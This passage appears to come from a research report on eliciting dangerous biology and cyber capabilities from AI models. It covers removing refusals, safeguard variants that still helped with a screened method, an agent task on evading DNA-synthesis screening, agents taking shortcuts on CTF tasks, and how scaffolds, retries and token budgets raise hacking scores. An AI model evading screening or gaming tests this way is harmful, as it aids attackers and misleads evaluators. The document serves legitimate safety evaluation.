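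The retrained gpt-oss was generally the strongest open-weight model, but by a small margin. It scored about the same as Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly higher than DeepSeek R1 on ProtocolQA. On Gryphon, its differences from the other three models were too small to distinguish from noise. Its clearest lead was on TroubleshootingBench, where the other models scored about 17% to 18% and even the released gpt-oss did significantly better. gpt-oss had an advantage in these comparisons because the other models had no browser and no extra training.

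SecureBio's results differed somewhat. On average, the retrained gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. SecureBio finished testing before Qwen3 and Kimi K2 came out, so its comparison doesn't include them. The results for o3 may differ because of the question formats, since o3's lead was largest on short-answer debugging and three of SecureBio's tests use lists of statements.

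According to OpenAI's model card, SecureBio also tested the retrained gpt-oss on longer design problems and agent tasks, and had people probe it by hand. In this wider assessment, the model stayed below o3 "in overall reliability and depth". A model can evidently match another on questions and still be less useful on long tasks.

### One model under several safeguards

Tests of closed models in 2026 distinguish refusal from inability more clearly, because developers gave evaluators several versions of the same model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compared versions of an OpenAI model with the same weights but different safeguards. One task tested whether the model, working as an agent, could get around the checks that DNA-synthesis companies use to catch dangerous orders.

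| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused on this task |
|---|---|
| Full production safeguards | 100% |
| External biology filters off, first version | 2.1% |
| External biology filters off, updated version | 100% |
| No biology safeguards | 0% |

The version without safeguards scored 69.8%. A tester with only the production version who counted refusals as zero would have recorded 0% for the same underlying model. On VCT, where SecureBio excludes refused questions from the score, four versions scored between about 59% and 62%. The safeguards changed what the model would do for a user but had little effect on its virology knowledge.

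OpenAI supplied the updated version after SecureBio reported the 2.1% figure. The first version had sometimes replaced a dangerous sequence with a harmless one and then helped with the method. SecureBio points out that such help could also apply to the dangerous sequence.

Scores that leave out refusals are hard to compare when models refuse different shares of a test. In SecureBio's April 2026 testing, GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% on HPCT and refused almost no questions. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 did better on the questions they answered, but they refused more than 90% and 35% of the test, respectively, and we don't know how they would have done on the rest. GPT-5.5's score is the most informative of the three because it covers nearly the whole test.

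Counting refusals as zero can also be wrong. On some protein-design tasks, GPT-5.5 declined the request, offered a safer alternative, and included much of the original answer in it. On one task, every run contained a refusal and the model still earned marks. If a is the average score on refused attempts, the formula becomes

S = (1 − r)q + ra.

When *r* = 1, the score is *a* instead of zero. An evaluator who checks only whether the answer opens with a refusal would miss this and underestimate what a user can get from a model with its safeguards on.

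r can also change over time. In *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), SecureBio reports that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. In early November 2026, the share of a set of harmless biology prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to about 57%. A refusal rate measured at launch may therefore be out of date a few months later, at least for a model hosted by its developer.

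There is less evidence on how much tools help. SecureBio gave every model in its main agent benchmark a command line, Python and specialist biology software, so the scores don't show how much the tools helped. GPT-5.5 sometimes lost marks on that benchmark through trivial mistakes, such as bad indentation in a Python script, which a better scaffold might catch. The gpt-oss study remains the clearest before-and-after comparison, but it covers only browsing. The benefit also depends on the task, and on GPQA, tools raised the released gpt-oss-120b's score by less than a point.

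### What a higher score says about real capability

Almost all of these tests are proxy evaluations, and a model could improve on them without making a biological attack much easier. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, examined the biology testing of eight AI companies. Most of the publicly described benchmarks were close to saturated, and the companies gave too little detail about their other tests for outsiders to judge them. Ho and Berg thought a low score was a good sign that a model added little risk, but that a high score was ambiguous.

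One of their criticisms applies to ProtocolQA, gpt-oss's weakest result. Models taking this test must find artificial errors in public procedures, but an attacker could look up the correct version, so a low score is less reassuring than it seems. TroubleshootingBench avoids much of this problem because its procedures are not online and its errors resemble ones people make in the lab. The retrained gpt-oss also fell short on that test, which makes it more likely that the weakness was real. In October, OpenAI still listed both tests in its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026).

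Ho and Berg also discuss two objections from people who doubt that chatbots can help amateurs make biological weapons. Laboratory work requires manual skill that people learn by doing, and equipment that is expensive and hard to buy unnoticed, and written tests don't measure either the skill or access to the equipment. Ho and Berg take the objections seriously but think some people overstate the importance of manual skill. They also supported Anthropic's decision to put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4, since the existing tests could not rule out the danger.

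A model can also score high with a method that works but isn't practical. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a version of the model without safeguards that set a record on SecureBio's DNA-screening test. The model found a way past some screening systems, but SecureBio judged that an attacker would find it inconvenient to carry out.

#### Novices at a computer

Two studies from February 2026 tested people instead of models. Zhang and colleagues, from Scale AI, SecureBio and several universities, gave 57 novices difficult computer-based biology problems. Some novices could use several leading AI models, and others had only the internet. Some tasks took up to 13 hours.

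AI access raised novices' average accuracy a little more than threefold, from about 5% to just over 17%. The headline figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is an odds ratio, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests with an expert score, though the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

The models alone often scored higher than novices using them. On MBCT, the best model scored 49% by itself, whereas assisted novices scored 25%. The novices evidently did not use the models' full ability, so a model's maximised performance can overstate what an inexperienced person will get from it. There were exceptions, including a set of very hard general questions on which the assisted novices beat every model.

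AI access made no clear difference on one long virology task, where novices with AI scored 53% and those without scored 58%. The organisers had given everyone the key published paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the AI group's advantage. That explanation would fit the browsing result for gpt-oss, since much of the help on such tasks seems to be finding the right information. But a missing instruction and some refusals make this comparison less reliable.

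Safeguards seem to have made little difference to these users, since about 90% of those with AI gave no sign of trouble getting past them. For many of the questions evaluators use as proxies, r is already low, even in commercial products.

#### Novices in a laboratory

The second study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in a real laboratory. It randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Everyone first had four hours of training in how to use AI.

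The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks that stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers gave them goals and a stocked laboratory but no instructions. The main outcome was whether participants finished all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
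|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Finished the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference in the main outcome could easily have been due to chance. The difference in cell growing just missed statistical significance, though it was significant among people who attended nearly every session (80% against 63%). The AI group also succeeded at that task about six days earlier, and had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 stages of the work that Hong and colleagues tracked.

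So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all the tasks in a statistical model after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may have done nothing or more than doubled the chance of success, but a fivefold effect looks very unlikely for these people and models.

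One of the models in the trial was o3, which had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, as METR (2026) notes. o3 had also outscored the retrained gpt-oss on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. A similar novice using the retrained gpt-oss in mid-2025 would therefore probably have done no better than the trial's AI group, which could choose from several strong models. This is a more direct reason for reassurance about novices using gpt-oss than any of the proxy scores, although it depends on a single trial with low statistical power.

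#### Explanations for the weak result

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know which questions to ask or when an answer is wrong, and that some skills are easier to learn by watching. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Participants may also have been poor at elicitation. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, even though the models could examine images. But heavier use didn't predict success at growing cells, so using the models more would probably not have been enough.

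Another explanation is that the models often gave wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong pieces of DNA or the wrong method for joining them. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, found these mistakes when they reviewed the participants' conversations for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Models from 2026 gave correct advice more often.

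If novices failed because they lacked manual skill, a better model or stronger elicitation would change little. If they failed because the advice was wrong, models that score higher on tests of that advice should help them more. The trial gives some support to the second explanation. Hong and colleagues had expected cell growing to be hard because it depends on sterile technique and a trained eye, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it. DNA assembly, which relies heavily on choosing the right materials, proved much harder than expected, and the models' errors did the most harm there.

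VCT scores have risen to about 61% since the trial, so the trial's result may already understate how much current models can help a novice. Hong and colleagues say it may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate, partly because people can build better tools around the models. The result might also overstate the danger, because participants had a working laboratory from the first day and never had to combine the separate tasks into one project.

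GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, an essay by one of the trial's organisers, says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects. It recommends running one about every six months to check the benchmarks, because a long trial can't fit into a commercial release schedule. Even a large effect in the laboratory would not mean an equally large increase in risk. Forecasters told the Forecasting Research Institute that they would associate a fivefold effect in a future trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

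Both studies were also about novices. Experts may gain more from the same model because they can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question. GPT-5.5 tended to give general direction but withhold practical details, which SecureBio's specialists thought would probably make it less useful to novices but might still help experienced people. GovAI's essay calls for pilot trials with experts to start now, since these trials will be considerably harder to design.

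## Cyber scores after extra training, better scaffolds and repeated attempts

In biology, OpenAI got most of its improvement in gpt-oss-120b by removing refusals. That couldn't work in cybersecurity because the released model refused none of the cyber tasks, so r in the formula S = (1 − r)q was already zero and only more skill could raise the score. OpenAI's extra training added very little, but other researchers have raised cyber scores a lot with far less money. The size of the gain seems to depend mainly on how much work people had already put into the model and its set-up.

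### What OpenAI trained and tested

Wallace and colleagues collected CTF tasks from public competitions and sorted most of them into high-school, collegiate and professional levels. They held back the professional tasks for the final test and used RL to train the model on the other 264, which covered fields such as cryptography, web applications and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). The model had a command line, standard security-testing software and a web browser. They used Cybench, a separate public benchmark of professional tasks, to decide when to stop training.

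A model with a browser could look up solutions, since people who enter these competitions often publish them. OpenAI blocked every site it could find that hosted a solution or a task's source code, and nearly every page that mentioned a task by name. It saw no cases of cheating.

The other test used five cyber ranges, of which OpenAI rated four easy and one medium. In the medium one, the agent had to work through several machines belonging to an online shop. OpenAI expected a security professional to finish all five ranges and solve most of the CTF tasks. It thought a poor result would be strong evidence that a model lacked skills it would need to carry out attacks by itself, but a good result would not prove that the model had reached High.

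The extra training raised the professional CTF score slightly, but the rise was within the margin of error. No version of gpt-oss beat o3 on any of the tests. Every model, including o3, scored 0% on the ranges unless OpenAI gave it hints.

Scoring below o3 is more reassuring in cybersecurity than in biology, because OpenAI considered o3's cyber capability well below its High threshold. The 0% scores on the cyber ranges are less informative, because a model that completed a quarter of a range before training and three quarters afterwards would have scored 0% both times. Those scores also date from mid-2025, and by April 2026 a closed model could finish AISI's 32-step range.

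### Why the training added so little

Wallace and colleagues point out that removing refusals and browsing, which helped most in biology, made little difference in cyber. The model had no refusals to remove. Even after training with the browser, it didn't try to use it in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something helpful in only 4%.

Most of the remaining failures had little to do with security. The model misjudged how long commands would take, wasted time on slow ones, called its tools incorrectly, neglected hints and gave up on promising approaches too soon. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on general agent work before release, so Wallace and colleagues weren't surprised that further training on security puzzles changed little.

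This is plausible, but OpenAI did not test it directly. It could have done so by giving the same cyber training to an earlier version of gpt-oss that had not yet had the agent training. The list of failures also suggests scaffold changes that OpenAI barely tried, such as warning the model that time is running out, or catching a badly formed command and asking for another.

OpenAI briefly tried methods other than RL and reported that none added more than four percentage points. It trained gpt-oss to imitate successful runs by a forerunner of o3, both as they were and after gpt-oss had reworded them to be closer to its own writing. Neither version helped. OpenAI also had the model propose k possible next steps at each point and choose the best one, which produced only a small gain, perhaps because the model wasn't much better at recognising a good step than at producing one.

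### What 367 attempts would buy

Attackers can try more than once, so cyber evaluations often use pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Wrong answers don't lower the score if one attempt succeeds, unlike in the majority voting that failed to help in biology. OpenAI calculated the error margins for its cyber results on pass@12.

To estimate how far more attempts could go, Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the professional CTF results:

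pass@k = 100(1 − (1 − p)^(k^a)).

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and a sets how much the extra attempts are worth. If a = 1, the attempts are independent, like rolls of a die. If a is below 1, later attempts add less, which Wallace and colleagues put down to retries resembling one another. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per task to reach 75%. (The caption to their graph gives the target as 50%, but the main text and the appendix both say 75%.)

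The paper doesn't report the fitted values of p and a, but an example shows how strong the effect is. If p were 0.2, seven independent attempts would be enough for a 75% chance of success, because 1 − 0.8^7 is 0.79. For the model to need 367 attempts instead, 367^a has to equal about 6.2, since 0.8^6.2 is 0.25. That gives a ≈ 0.31, so 367 real attempts would be worth about six independent ones. With p at 0.1 or 0.3, a would be 0.44 or 0.23, and 367 real attempts would still be worth far fewer independent ones.

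A low value of a doesn't prove that the model keeps repeating itself, because tasks of unequal difficulty flatten the curve in the same way. For example, a model might have a 90% chance of solving each of 20 easy tasks, a 5% chance on each of 40 harder ones, and a 0.1% chance on each of 40 that are harder still. Its average score on one attempt is 20%, as before, and every attempt is independent.

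| Attempts per task | Independent attempts, equal tasks | Formula with a = 0.31 | Independent attempts, unequal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 7 | 79% | 33% | 32% |
| 12 | 93% | 38% | 39% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 60% | 64% |
| 367 | nearly 100% | 75% | 72% |

The last two columns would be hard to tell apart in real data. The first few attempts solve the easy tasks, and after that the score rises slowly because only hard tasks are left.

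If retries resemble one another, an attacker can do much better by changing something between attempts. If instead the tasks just differ in difficulty, an attacker who will take any of a hundred targets can succeed on the easy ones after a few tries, but one who needs a particular hard target may keep failing. In the example, a task from the hardest group takes about 700 attempts for a 50% chance of success.

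The formula also assumes that the score eventually reaches 100%. If the model can't solve some tasks no matter how many attempts it gets, OpenAI's estimate of 367 could be too low. It could also be too high for an attacker who learns from each failure. Wallace and colleagues themselves call the estimate naive.

### When an attacker can keep trying

Hundreds of attempts are realistic for some attacks. Wallace and colleagues give the example of a well-resourced group searching open-source code for flaws on its own machines, but they think needing that many attempts would probably deter anyone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

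*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) bases its threat model on whether a failed attempt makes the next one harder. An attacker analysing a program on their own computer can reset it after every failure and start again. A website, however, may lock an account after several wrong passwords or block the attacker's address. The paper treats targets like the website as allowing only one attempt.

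If each attempt on a live system carries an independent 1% risk of discovery, an attacker has a 93% chance of making seven attempts unnoticed, but only about a 2.5% chance of making 367. An attacker who can build a copy of the target can make most of the failed attempts there, in which case the live system's defences protect against only the final attempt.

Wei and colleagues give two other reasons why repeated attempts suit hacking. Attackers usually know at once whether they have got in, and the possible profits can justify a large computing bill.

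### Two old tests with poor set-ups

Meta's CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, on which Project Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5% to 100%, originally tested models under very restrictive conditions. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, report that the model received a program's full source code and had to reply with a single input that would break it. It could not write out any reasoning, run the program or correct a near miss. Naptime's scaffold let the model reason at length and gave it a code browser, Python and a debugger.

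Repeated attempts raised GPT-4 Turbo's score less than the new scaffold did. With Meta's prompt, the model scored 2% with one attempt and 20% with twenty. All of its successes in those runs earned only partial credit, so Glazunov and Brand expected the score to level off at around 50% however many attempts it had. With the new scaffold, it scored 71% on the first attempt.

The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo barely improved with the same scaffold, scoring 21% with twenty attempts compared with 19% under the old prompt. Glazunov and Brand thought that smaller models struggled to coordinate so many tools. Scores were also low because the instructions left out the fact that the model had to exploit a flaw. Glazunov and Brand added one sentence stating this, and the score of another small model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rose from 26% to as much as 72%.

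The benchmark's other memory tests show how easily a change in measurement can be mistaken for better elicitation. GPT-4 Turbo's score on one attempt rose from 16% to 36%, but 16 of those 20 points appeared as soon as Glazunov and Brand added a tool that detects memory errors more consistently, before they changed anything about how the model worked. After they removed an unintended easy solution from some tasks, the model's score with twenty attempts fell from 76% to 55%.

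The second case is InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 hacking puzzles at high-school level. The benchmark's creators had reported solving 40% with GPT-4, and Google DeepMind had reported 29% with Gemini 1.0. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research, 2024) reported 95%, using existing OpenAI models without training them.

Those percentages come from different models, so comparing them exaggerates the effect of the set-up, but Turtayev and colleagues also tested GPT-4o under both conditions. It solved 43 of 85 tasks in the benchmark's usual set-up, with ten attempts at each task. It solved 79 in their best set-up with only five attempts at each, while doing all the planning and acting itself.

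Most of the improvements were simple fixes to the old set-up, which showed the model only the first 500 characters of each command's output, let it remember five steps, and stopped it after ten. Turtayev and colleagues relaxed these limits and installed the tools that the model kept trying to use. They also had it reason before each command and make a plan partway through. No single change was decisive, and removing them one at a time reduced the number of tasks solved by between two and eight out of 81.

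The best previous result, 72% with a more elaborate scaffold, was closer to Turtayev and colleagues' result than it looks. The earlier team counted all 100 tasks, whereas Turtayev and colleagues left out 15, mostly because the tasks relied on web pages or servers that were no longer available. If the earlier scaffold had failed all 15, it would have scored 85% on the other 85 tasks.

Memorisation may also have raised the scores. When Turtayev and colleagues told an agent to submit answers without solving anything, it got nine right. They considered seven of those easy, but suspected the models had seen part of the benchmark in training. They still believed the improvement was real, and memorisation can't easily explain why the same model did so much better in a new set-up.

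### Training and refining open models

The next three studies used open-weight models, so they are closer to what an outsider could do with gpt-oss. Wei and colleagues started with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and limited themselves to eight hours on one advanced chip, which cost less than $36. They used no help from human experts or stronger models. The basic agent solved 58% of the 36 InterCode-CTF tasks set aside for testing, with one attempt at each.

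The reported improvement of more than 40% is relative, so it means a score above 81%, not 98%. Part of the gain comes from counting retries, because the score before the improvement allowed one attempt and the score after it allowed several. That comparison is fair for an attacker who can reset the target, but it is much less informative about someone who gets only one chance.

The best method was to have the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure. This solved more tasks than plain retries, even though the budget covered at most 15 rounds of rewriting, compared with 33 retries. This is some evidence that plain retries resemble one another and that a more careful attacker would need fewer attempts than OpenAI's figure of 367, since OpenAI's curve covers only repetition of the same attempt.

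Training the model on its own successes also helped. After Wei and colleagues trained it on 33 successful runs from practice tasks, it did better on the test tasks at every number of attempts they tried. Training for twice as long was less useful. The model did better on its first attempt at the practice tasks, but its answers became more alike, so it gained less from retries.

A group of mostly Amazon researchers ran larger training efforts. In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) argued that open models were bad at CTF tasks mainly because they had seen few examples of an agent working through one. Competitors publish plenty of written solutions, but the systems they attacked often disappear after the competition. Zhuo and colleagues had one language model play the competitor while another, which could see the written solution, imitated the computer's replies. This produced 9,464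 simulated runs to train on without using any real system.

In a second project, *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the systems instead, setting up 658 working challenges. They let two open models attempt the challenges and kept 486 of the successful runs. Both projects then trained Qwen3-32B to imitate the runs they had collected.

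| Benchmark | Qwen3-32B as released | After Cyber-Zero | After CTF-Dojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF (high school, 91 tasks) | 65.9% | 82.4% | 83.5% |
| NYU CTF Bench (university, 192 tasks) | 4.7% | 13.5% | 10.4% |
| Cybench (professional, 40 tasks) | 5.0% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| All 323 tasks | 22.0% | 33.4% | 31.9% |

The overall gains of 11.4 and 9.9 points amount to about 37 and 32 more tasks solved. On Cybench, both projects raised the number of tasks the model solved from two to seven, so the percentages there are based on very few successes. In the CTF-Dojo experiments, the 32-billion-parameter model's score rose almost linearly as the number of runs increased from zero to 486, so more runs would probably have raised it further.

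Some of this improvement may come from learning to use the scaffold rather than learning about security. Zhuo and colleagues also trained a model that other researchers had specialised for fixing software. Before the cyber training, it solved 12.7% of the tasks, while a closely related general model solved 23.2%. Its earlier training had apparently made it worse at using an unfamiliar scaffold. Cyber-Zero training raised its score to 26.3%. This was a larger gain than Qwen3-32B's, but the final score was only slightly above the general model's starting score.

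Models can also capture flags through shortcuts. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag? (2026)* analysed 1,400 attempts by six models and found that genuine solutions look very different from shortcuts. Genuine solutions work through the stages of an attack, from studying the target to exploiting it. CTF-Dojo selected training runs that captured the flag, so a model trained on them could have learned some shortcuts. Those shortcuts would raise its score on similar puzzles without making it much more useful to an attacker.

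### Why the gains differ so much

CTF-Dojo and OpenAI both trained a model to imitate another model's successful runs. Qwen3-32B gained almost ten points in CTF-Dojo, while OpenAI's gpt-oss gained practically nothing. This difference fits OpenAI's explanation, since OpenAI had already taught gpt-oss many of the basic agent skills that Qwen3-32B still had to learn. The old prompting studies fit the same pattern, because their large gains came from repairing set-ups that had stopped the models from reasoning, using tools or finishing their work.

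Task difficulty may also explain part of the contrast. CTF-Dojo's largest gain was on high-school tasks. OpenAI had used the easier sets for training, so it reported the retrained model's results only on professional tasks and the ranges, which would not show improvement on easier tasks. But Qwen3-32B also improved on Cybench's professional tasks, so difficulty is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

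Tests from 2026 further support the explanation. In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) built three increasingly complex scaffolds and ran GPT-5 three times in each scaffold on 30 web-hacking tasks. The simplest was a single agent. The second added an evaluator that could send back a poor step, and the third also had a planner.

| Scaffold with GPT-5 | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved all three times | Successful runs |
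|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 19 of 30 | 12 | 45 of 90 |
| With evaluator | 19 of 30 | 14 | 50 of 90 |
| With evaluator and planner | 19 of 30 | 16 | 53 of 90 |

The better scaffolds made GPT-5 more consistent but did not increase the number of tasks it could solve. Its average success rate on one run rose from 50% to 59%, while pass@3, the share of tasks solved at least once in three runs, stayed at 63%. For an attacker who can keep trying, the scaffolds mostly saved money, cutting the average cost of a task from $0.90 to $0.59. They would help an attacker with only one chance more.

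Changing the model made a much bigger difference. In the simplest scaffold, the older GPT-4.1 solved only 9 of the 30 tasks. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, also solved 19 with Claude Opus 4.5 in a single run, although it isn't designed specifically for hacking. It struggled with the same kinds of task as the other scaffolds, which suggests a limit in the models. But a better scaffold may exist. Bouchari and colleagues note that others have reported much higher scores on this benchmark, though without publishing enough for anyone to check them.

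This reverses an older pattern. In 2024 work cited by Gringras and Salahshoor, METR found that differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions on some agent tasks. Ordinary software engineering may have changed in a similar way. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents and notes that an agent with about 100 lines of code has published benchmark scores in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger. The comparison is rough, because the developers measured the scores themselves, with different models and at different times, but it fits AISI's finding that scaffolds now add less on software tasks than they did in late 2024.

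Scaffolds can still matter for a less capable model. In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) ran one mid-level model in five scaffolds on 33 Cybench tasks. It solved 7 tasks in the worst scaffold and 15 in each of the two best. When four scaffolds ran in parallel and shared notes, the model solved 19. The researchers avoided a leading model because it would have solved the easier tasks in any scaffold, making the differences smaller.

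These results need some caution because most of the team works for Alias Robotics, which develops the model and some of the scaffolds. The lowest-scoring scaffold also had a strict spending limit, so budget may explain part of the gap. Sharing notes added only two tasks compared with running the same four scaffolds separately, and that difference could be luck.

The studies suggest that scaffolds help models of middling ability most. A very weak model such as GPT-3.5 Turbo may be unable to use the tools, and a strong model with plenty of agent training may need little guidance. However, the studies used different tasks, and none ran a weak, a middling and a strong model through the same set of scaffolds. Bouchari and colleagues came close, but they tested GPT-4.1 only in the simplest scaffold.

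It is therefore hard to say how much a better scaffold would have helped gpt-oss. Like GPT-5, it had extensive agent training, but it also had trouble with time limits and tool calls, and scaffolds have fixed similar weaknesses in other models. OpenAI's experiments are good evidence that training on a few hundred more CTF tasks would not have made gpt-oss much better at hacking, but they are much weaker evidence about what an outsider could gain by building better software around it.

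## How larger token budgets raise cyber scores

OpenAI's estimate that gpt-oss-120b would need 367 attempts per task counted separate attempts. An evaluator can also let a single attempt run longer by raising its token budget (a token is a word or part of a word). This takes no training and little expertise, and it can raise cyber scores considerably for models released since late 2025.

### What an agent does with a longer attempt

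An agent working on a security task runs a command, reads the result and decides what to try next. With a small token budget, it may have to stop after following one or two leads. A larger budget lets it examine more of the target, abandon an approach that isn't working and test an idea before relying on it.

A total token budget runs out faster than its size suggests because the model re-reads the history of the attempt at every step, and those tokens count each time. Once the history reaches 100,000 tokens, each new command uses at least that many, so 50 million tokens allow about 500 such steps.

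The history also has to fit in the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Evaluators get around this limit with context compaction, in which the model summarizes its earlier work when the history grows too long and continues from the summary. The summary may leave out a detail that matters later, but without compaction the attempt would end when the window was full.

According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, larger token budgets used to mostly raise costs and add little to performance, because many earlier models lost track of what they had done, recovered badly from failures and planned poorly over long stretches. Tillman (2026) suggests a reason in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*. Early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 seem to have gained from extra tokens only up to the most they had used per task in training, while some newer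 models keep improving well past that point. Tillman thinks developers began to master this only within the past year, and perhaps only in some fields. Outsiders can't easily check this, because developers don't publish how much computing power they use per task in training.

### The AISI and Irregular experiments

AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the security skills of AI models, each ran models on part of its private collection of cyber tasks with unusually large budgets. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used some form of compaction and compared models from November 2025 with earlier ones.

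The newer models benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow, and the older models benefited less. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability.

AISI's success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. If S(B) is the success rate with a budget of B tokens, and B₀ is some starting budget, then

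S(B) = S(B₀) + b log₂(B/B₀),

where b is the gain per doubling. To illustrate what is at stake, AISI describes a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a 25-fold increase, or 4.6 doublings, so b is about 5.4 points. Going from 2 million to 10 million tokens adds 12.5 points, and going from 10 million to 50 million adds another 12.5 for five times as many extra tokens. Reaching 50% would take about 660 million tokens, if the pattern held that far.

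AISI's *More compute, more capability* helps explain the shape of the curve. It compares the fewest tokens that any agent needed to solve a task with the time a skilled person would take, across 78 of AISI's CTF tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. The tokens needed rose as a power of the human time, with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0, so a task ten times as long needed roughly 5 to 10 times as many tokens. If a test contains equal numbers of 1-hour, 2-hour, 4-hour and 8-hour tasks, each doubling of the budget therefore makes a similar number of additional tasks solvable. The value of b depends on the evaluator's choice of tasks as well as on the model, so 5.4 points per doubling would not carry over to a different test.

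A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, which distorts estimates of a model's time horizon. AISI defines this horizon as the length of task, in expert time, that a model completes 80% of the time. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. For the leading models of mid-2026, the same change raised the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is rough, since the longest task in AISI's collection in May took 12 hours. Progress also looks faster with the larger budget, as the trend for models from the previous year was about 60% steeper, which shortens the doubling time by about 38%.

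Newer models don't always need the larger budget. In May, Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted Anthropic model, completed all six of AISI's longest CTF tasks on every attempt with 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them and solved the sixth reliably once AISI removed the token cap. A larger budget can add little to a test where the model already solves almost every task, so the largest gains appear on tasks just beyond what it can do with a small budget.

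In the joint study, AISI could not say precisely how much of the gain came from the scaffold and how much from the model, although models with the same type of scaffold differed in how well they used extra tokens. AISI also ran too few attempts to estimate the success rates precisely.

### Cost per success

At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's attempts averaged from under $1 on easy tasks to about $20 on most hard ones, and a few tasks cost nearly $100 per attempt. These are small sums for an attacker with one target. Evaluators pay more because they need to run many tasks and repeat each one. At $10 per attempt, running 71 tasks five times each would cost about $3,550 for one model.

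Irregular proposed judging whether an attack is economically feasible by its cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high with a very small token budget because almost every attempt fails. It falls as a larger budget allows more successes, but eventually rises again because the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts in which the model has already made a fatal mistake or met a problem it can't solve.

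AISI's hypothetical model shows how this works. Suppose that tokens cost $0.20 per million and that every attempt uses its whole budget.

| Token budget | Success rate | Cost of one attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 million | 1.3% | $0.25 | $19 |
| 2 million | 5% | $0.40 | $8 |
| 3 million | 8.1% | $0.60 | $7 |
| 10 million | 17.5% | $2 | $11 |
| 50 million | 30% | $10 | $33 |

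Cost per success is lowest at about 3 million tokens, where the model still fails more than nine times in ten. AISI suggests that evaluators look for this low point to avoid overspending, but in this example an evaluator who stopped there would miss most of what the model can do. The low point is useful for estimating how cheaply an attacker could break into many easy targets. For an attacker who wants one difficult target, the value of success matters more. Each additional success between 10 million and 50 million tokens costs $64, far less than many break-ins are worth.

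The attacker could instead spend the same $10 on five attempts of 10 million tokens each. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 62% of the time, twice as often as the single long attempt. But the shorter attempts wouldn't help with tasks like the 8% in AISI's study that no model solved within 10 million tokens.

### A long attack on a simulated network

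The effect of budget is easiest to see on a long task such as The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step cyber range, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. The agent starts with access to a network of about 20 machines and must explore it, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and finally take data from a protected database. AISI records how many steps the agent completes, so an unfinished attempt still earns partial credit, unlike in OpenAI's ranges, where every model scored zero without hints.

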